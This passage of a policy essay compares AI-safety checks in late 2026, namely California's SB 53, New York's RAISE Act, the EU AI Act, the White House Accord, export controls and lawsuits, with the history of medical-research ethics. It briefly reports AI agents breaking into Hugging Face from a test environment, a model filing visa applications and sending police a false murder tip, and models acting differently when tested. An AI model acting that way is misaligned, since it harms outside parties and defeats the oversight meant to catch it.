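In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have broken SB 53 when it released its Astra models. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one on loss of control, and the group said it had not published them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In February the group had similarly complained that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model at the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous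 and that it had meant the requirement only for models that could also work on their own for long periods.

Before 2026, OpenAI's interpretation of its own framework would have been final. Under SB 53, a judge could now reject that interpretation, but only if the attorney general brings a case, because the law doesn't let the Midas Project sue.

The attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already begun a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in in August. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal order to hand over information, as his office announced in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The subpoena allowed him to demand material that OpenAI had not chosen to publish. He was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

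California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that he accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and calls it a public nuisance.

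A public nuisance is conduct that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a whole community. A state can sue over one without showing that the company broke its own safety framework. A court can also order the defendant to end the nuisance, which could restrict OpenAI far more than a fine of $1 million. But this centuries-old law developed around problems like polluted rivers and blocked roads, so it is hard to predict how a judge will apply it to training an AI model.

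Private plaintiffs have sued too. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer-fraud law in the Hugging Face incident. They argue that the company is liable even if its agents acted autonomously. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to stop further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings about the danger.

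None of these cases had produced a final judgment by early December, but they may still be affecting the companies. Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its share offering, according to Duball. A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them even if its framework doesn't cover them, though a lawsuit usually comes after the harm.

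### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies. The attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a final text without that ban, so New York too will require companies to disclose information and report incidents but will not decide whether a model is safe enough. Ziosi and colleagues say that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

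The European Union has much stronger powers, at least on paper. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to create systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to spread across the EU. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

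A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

Under the code, companies give the European Commission's AI Office their safety frameworks and a detailed report on each model with systemic risk. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is hurt. The code would therefore cover an accident like the Hugging Face break-in more clearly than SB 53 does.

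Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model, so a dangerous one could be on sale for some time before officials acted. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer in its first four months with these powers, but it has to investigate and hear a company's defence before it can fine it, so four months is too short a time to conclude much.

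### The White House Accord

The US government has no equivalent law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026) says the text is under 400 words long.

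*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of checks that the accord asks for. A company should have controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should also stop models from breaking into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. All three layers report to a committee of independent directors, which should make sure the company fixes any problems.

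The signatories first set dates on 3 December, agreeing to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They committed to "minimum internal standards" for those controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company will only "aim" to have its board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

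It will be easy to see whether a company has hired an auditor by December 31, but much harder to tell what the auditor is checking, because companies can hire auditors a month before their standards must be in place. Those standards are also internal, so two companies could pass audits of very different quality. None of the four layers calls for the auditor to publish its findings or send them to the government.

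Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues ran an experiment on a similar arrangement for pollution audits in Gujarat, India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally picked and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

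The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't be credited to independent payment alone. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a polluting factory, so a bad audit could have serious consequences. But the White House could copy much of the design by having its task force assign auditors from a common pool, and the companies could still pay for it.

The internal team is weak in a different way, because managers can ignore it. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. The accord calls for a board committee that hears directly from both the team and the auditor, which could help. This committee may be the most useful of the four layers if its directors are willing to overrule a chief executive.

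The accord specifies no penalty for companies that do not comply. Trump called it "morally binding". The text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

The administration sounded tougher ten days later, after Anthropic reported that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a State Department website. The Philadelphia police separately said that an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a murder. The Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees the accord, told all AI companies that they must disclose such incidents immediately and repair the damage, and said this process was "not optional." Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, point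 out that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that failed to report an incident. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the demand a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

The task force formally began work on 15 October, with 120 days to decide how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it commissioned the President's science advisers to report on risks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of its leaders, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for reporting incidents, and that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its meeting. For now, the government depends on companies to report their own accidents, much as the Division of Research Grants depended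 on universities to do in the early 1970s.

### Early access to models and export controls

At the start of June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security, that invited companies to give security agencies access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could then look for dangerous abilities, especially in cyberattacks. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) dates the order to the day before OpenAI published its own proposal for federal rules.

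On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Export controls allow the department to require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with foreigners in the United States. A company that offers a model online to customers around the world is vulnerable to such an order, and deliberate violations can be crimes. Anthropic's models became available again on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

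An October 2026 analysis on the legal site Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that these events amount to licensing in practice, even though the June order explicitly disclaims any licensing requirement. A company that has watched a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks will hesitate to refuse a "voluntary" review or to launch a model over officials' objections.

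The argument is persuasive about the pressure on companies, but it is less clear that the government has anything as orderly as a licensing system. Licence applicants can normally read the criteria, see a deadline and appeal a refusal. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies met officials at the White House in early August to end confusion about the rules for frontier models, but the government kept the rules private and smaller developers were unhappy about it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework.

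A small developer may therefore be unable to find out what it has to do, like the researchers in 1953 whose service never passed on the Pentagon's secret order. The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the Commerce Department acted on a real danger, and whether it would treat a company with better political connections the same way. Some details of a test for dangerous abilities need to stay secret, because publishing them could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. But publishing the criteria for withdrawing a model would reveal few of those details.

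Even so, the export-control order is the only case here in which an outside body made an AI company stop offering a finished model. It worked within days and did not depend on Anthropic's framework.

### The checks compared

The table covers what each check allowed by early December 2026. SB 53 and the Accord depend heavily on what companies disclose, while the Commission and the courts can demand more.

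| Check | What outsiders can see | What they can withhold or impose | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published frameworks and model reports; incident reports and summaries of internal risks, sent to the state | Up to $1 million per violation | Complaints about OpenAI from the Midas Project; no known penalty |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published frameworks; incident reports within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Not in force until January 2027 |
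| EU AI Act | Documents, incident reports and the model itself, if the Commission asks | Fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market | No known fine; enforcement powers began in August 2026 |
| White House Accord | Auditors and directors see what the company shows them | No stated penalty | Deadlines in December 2026 and January 2027 |
| June 2026 order | Models up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees | Nothing under the order itself | The administration has not published the terms |
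| Export controls | Whatever the company or other agencies supply | A ban on supplying a model abroad or to foreigners without a licence | Anthropic withdrew two models for 19 days |
| Lawsuits | Evidence obtained by subpoena or during the case | Damages, penalties and court orders | Several cases against AI companies, undecided |

### The argument over voluntary rules

*White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as proof that the government could work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump argued to reporters that the models were so complex that it was "very hard" for an outsider to get into them. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a start, with more to follow.

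*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the commitment "in many ways a positive step" but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Supporters have a good point that voluntary agreements can take effect faster than laws. The companies signed the accord about two months after the Hugging Face break-in. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until more than five years later. Laws can also go out of date. Duball reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the principles in an earlier House report on AI were obsolete because the technology had changed. Ziosi and colleagues, who support SB 53, agree that acting too early could lock in policies that don't work. They conclude that a law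 should let companies design their own safety practices and give the government power to verify the results.

Companies' expertise is a reason to let them help design the tests, but it doesn't justify letting them choose the auditor, because an outside evaluator can also employ people who understand the models. A company may need the flexibility to replace a test that no longer detects a danger, but it doesn't need the freedom to lower its standard because a competitor has done so.

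Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, rejects the voluntary approach. He told NPR, as Duball reports, that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the harm. He argues that the race leads developers to make unsafe decisions that harm the public. The race explains the companies' behaviour better than bad faith does, because even a careful company can lose customers by waiting. But Pascal goes too far in saying that only these measures can reduce the harm, since Anthropic added safeguards in May 2025 under its own policy, with little legal pressure.

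Binding rules would help most with the clauses that let companies relax their safeguards if rivals do. OpenAI has asked for a stronger SB 53 and proposed its own federal rules, perhaps partly because a law would also bind its competitors. It may also expect to influence the rules, or to afford compliance more easily than small companies could. These motives don't make a rule bad, but they are reasons to look closely at who would write it and who would pay for the checks.

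## How far the record of medical research applies to AI companies

By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI. Many of these principles were close to the four classic principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought this agreement was misleading. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), he argued that medicine had supports for its principles that AI developers lacked. If he is right, we should expect AI companies' codes to achieve even less than doctors' codes did.

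### What medicine had and AI lacks

Doctors are expected to put patients first, and the law backs this with a fiduciary duty to act in the patient's interest. An AI company owes that duty mainly to its shareholders. Doctors also inherit centuries of argument about what makes a good doctor, while AI developers come from many fields with different habits. Medicine puts its principles into daily practice through tested methods such as ethics committees and professional boards. Negligent doctors can be sued for malpractice or lose their licences, whereas software engineers can keep working after a professional society expels them.

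The point about shareholders still holds for frontier companies, though Anthropic is a partial exception because of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The point about tradition also holds, since Anthropic's first safety framework dates only from 2023.

Mittelstadt's complaint about methods is more out of date. He objected that developers had to work out for themselves what words like "fair" and "human dignity" required. The Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 still have this problem, but a safety framework lists particular abilities and specifies who decides whether a model has them. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) reports that companies have struggled to put AI ethics into practice, although researchers have proposed and studied many ways of doing it. But Mittelstadt asked for proven methods, and nobody has yet shown that a company's thresholds reliably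 detect a dangerous ability in time.

He was too pessimistic in thinking stronger legal accountability unlikely in the near term. California and the European Union can now fine AI companies, and California has sued OpenAI.

*Technology as uncharted territory* (2024) says that many AI ethicists have come to share his doubts about principles. It also criticises the habit of treating AI as new moral territory that needs principles written from scratch. This is a good criticism of a hospital or bank that writes new AI principles when it already has rules about patients or customers. It applies less well to a company deciding whether to train a more dangerous model, because no older rules cover that decision.

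### Doctors had these supports and still didn't ask

American doctors in 1950 shared an aim and a long tradition, and were subject to licensing and malpractice law, but they still commonly experimented on patients without asking their consent. Courts had already ruled on the subject. Frankel describes a 1767 case in which an English court found against a surgeon who had tried a new procedure without the patient's consent. In 1935 a Michigan court accepted that medical progress required some experiments, but said that doctors needed the patient's knowledge and consent and must not stray too far from accepted methods.

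These rulings may have changed so little partly because courts relied on the profession to define acceptable practice. A patient who sued would have been asking a judge to hold a doctor to a standard that most other doctors did not follow.

The duty to the patient may even have made doctors less likely to seek consent. Mittelstadt notes that the AMA's 1847 code stressed a paternalistic duty to do good. A doctor who believed he was already acting in his patient's interest could easily think that discussing consent was unnecessary or unkind. The NIH also trusted in professional duty. Its grant panels relied on their members' judgment, and an official told Frankel that nearly all the members belonged to a profession with a code.

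In 1950 medicine lacked one of the supports Mittelstadt describes, because few institutions had committees to review the ethics of research before the 1966 funding rule. The four principles that AI groups later borrowed came after that rule, so medical researchers already needed a committee's permission when their profession adopted them.

Mittelstadt suggests licensing the developers of high-risk AI. Chester Southam's case is a reason for caution, since he kept practising after the state had found him guilty of fraud. Licensing the company might work better than licensing each engineer, because the company decides what to train and release. It would also fit Mittelstadt's advice to focus less on individual wrongdoers and more on the organisations that employ them.

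Mittelstadt is right that AI companies lack much of what doctors had, but this matters less than he suggests. Those advantages did little for research patients until someone outside the experiment started to check it.

### Differences that help and differences that hurt

Frontier AI companies are easier to oversee because there are so few of them. In the 1960s officials thought the government couldn't watch tens of thousands of research grants and contracts. The Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies in July 2026, and a modest staff could read everything nine companies submitted. But each of these companies is much more powerful than a single hospital was. A regulator that stopped one hospital's research would still have had hundreds of other hospitals, while a government that stopped a leading AI company might lose a supplier it depends on.

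Commercial rivalry makes voluntary codes weaker. Academic doctors competed too, but a professor who published second usually kept his job. An AI company that falls behind can lose customers and investors. The leading safety frameworks already let companies relax their safeguards if rivals relax theirs. Mittelstadt thinks that without a major change in regulation, putting principles into practice will remain "a competitive, not cooperative, process".

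The people at risk also differ. A doctor could ask a research patient for consent because the patient was in the room. An AI company can't get consent from everyone a cyberattack might harm, so the Nuremberg Code's central rule, consent, has no direct equivalent for this kind of danger. The AEC's dose limits are a closer model, since they were meant to keep people safe whether or not anyone had asked for their consent. Mittelstadt also cites evidence that professionals behave less ethically when they are far from their potential victims. But the victims of an AI accident may be better able to defend themselves. Hugging Face had engineers and lawyers, whereas many research patients were poor, very sick or unaware of the experiment.

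Tests of AI models are much easier to check than consent was. If a company keeps the model, an outsider with access can run the same test again, but nobody can replay a conversation from a hospital ward in 1953. A repeated test can still miss an ability that the testers don't know how to elicit, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. How a company reached its decision is much harder to check, because rerunning a test won't reveal whether an executive dismissed a warning in a meeting.

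Trade secrecy is probably less of an obstacle than military secrecy was. The Pentagon classified its rule on human experiments, while AI companies publish their safety commitments. According to ACHRE's overview in the Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments*, the committee needed obscure and newly declassified records to show that senior officials had discussed requirements for such experiments early in the Cold War. California's attorney general, by contrast, could subpoena OpenAI within weeks of opening his investigation. But a company can still hide its test results as long as nobody with legal power asks for them.

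### Chips, cloud computing and permission to release

The AEC could enforce its dose limits because researchers needed its isotopes, and advanced chips are the most obvious equivalent in AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons why computing power is suitable for control. Large training runs need so much equipment and electricity that outsiders can detect them, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and the number of operations is a rough measure of what a model can do. The paper also lists 20 ways of using hardware to monitor developers, verify their claims or enforce rules, and rates each on a scale from speculative to ready to use.

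*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a scheme very similar to the isotope programme. Because the newest chips are scarce, a government could restrict access to developers who join a regulatory scheme. Only developers who accepted oversight could then train potentially risky frontier systems.

But a company can use its chips for years, whereas a hospital had to keep ordering iodine-131, which loses half its radioactivity in about eight days. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2025 proposal that would deal with this by requiring continuous licensing for the chips that run certain frontier models, with tamper-resistant security modules. The amount of computing is also only a proxy for danger, whereas the radiation dose was itself the hazard.

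The same paper argues that the main obstacle is getting countries to adopt such controls, not making them work. The US government has already used its power over chip exports for another purpose, letting Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

Rented cloud computing is closer to isotopes in that the customer needs it every day and the provider can cut it off at once. But some of the largest providers, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI models, so they would be judging their competitors or themselves.

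Permission to release a model is the control that the US government has actually used. In June 2026, officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch of GPT-5.6, and the company held back a broad release until they cleared it in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

This power has a much weaker legal basis than the AEC's control of its own isotopes. Just Security, a legal site, argues that the June executive order could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without authority from Congress. The AEC also told applicants its conditions. By contrast, Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that in October it was still unclear which models the administration's unpublished framework covered.

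Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary, but adds that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. The Center for American Progress also accepts that the executive branch may need to restrict a model temporarily, as long as it discloses the restriction and the courts can review it. These conditions are reasonable and would bring the system much closer to what the AEC had.

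Even a well-run system of this kind would check some dangers too late. The AEC reviewed an experiment before it began, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment. The AEC could also refuse the next shipment, whereas a company that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download loses control of them (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

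### Codes as drafts of later law

The strongest case for voluntary codes is that they do much of the preparation for a later law, even if no one obeys them at first. A code gives lawmakers wording they can borrow, and a company or university that tries to follow one has to hire staff and set up committees.

The 1966 funding rule partly supports this argument. Frankel describes a trial version that began in March 1965, when the National Heart Institute's advisory council adopted a procedure for hazardous research. The institute could withhold a grant until the applicant's institution accepted responsibility for the procedure in writing. In July an NIH committee adopted the basic principles of this arrangement for the other institutes, seven months before the Surgeon General issued his rule.

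The ethical codes contributed much less to the 1966 rule. Shannon told the service's advisory council that earlier codes suited particular circumstances and did not apply generally. The council agreed that a restrictive code was neither possible nor warranted, and the service let each institution choose its own ethical principles. The codes' wording did eventually reach the law. The Congressional Research Service traces the later federal regulations partly to the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, and sixteen federal agencies adopted a common version of those regulations in 1991. The Nuremberg judges' principles took decades to reach the law, whereas officials had reused the Heart Institute's procedure within months.

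AI companies' frameworks became law much faster, in a little over two years. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other companies already followed. The frameworks very probably made the bill easier to write and pass, since legislators could point to existing documents. A law that mostly requires what companies already do will not change their conduct much at first, but it is valuable because it makes it harder for them to stop.

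Even that protection is limited, because a company can still drop a commitment openly. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. It said the law ensured that companies could not abandon such commitments "quietly", and it soon openly dropped its promise to pause.

### Codes as substitutes for law

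Mittelstadt worries that companies' declarations give policymakers a reason not to regulate. Experimental evidence from environmental policy supports this. For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz told voters, activists and government officials about companies' voluntary environmental programmes. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation.

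The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. In a 2017 version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues had reported that it appeared only when nearly all of them did. This should worry anyone who wants AI laws, because getting a handful of frontier companies to sign a pledge is much easier than getting a whole manufacturing industry to sign one. The experiments were about the environment, though, and measured people's responses to a description of a programme, so they can't show how often pledges have actually stopped laws.

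The history of the 1966 rule shows some signs of the same thing. In September 1965 Congressman Cornelius Gallagher, who was investigating invasions of privacy, pressed the government to protect people who took personality tests in federally funded research. A senior health official, Philip Lee, replied that a "voluntary cooperative effort" would do this best. Dael Wolfle, a member of the advisory council, later told Frankel that the council had wanted its rule both to protect subjects and to assure Congress and the public that researchers would follow good practice. Reassuring Congress is not a bad motive, but it makes a stronger law less likely.

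Something similar seems to have happened in 1974. According to a timeline in CSPO's *Health Research Policy*, the NIH and the Food and Drug Administration strongly preferred writing their own regulations to accepting an independent oversight body. The department published its regulations about six weeks before the National Research Act became law. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, says the Act's sponsors had wanted a permanent national commission but settled for one that would last less than three years.

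Voluntary rules don't always prevent laws, since California passed SB 53 after the leading companies had published their frameworks. They may have more influence on which parts of a proposal become law. In 1974, Congress kept the existing local committees but left out the independent board that Jay Katz had proposed. California kept the companies' frameworks in 2025 but left out the proposed outside audits.
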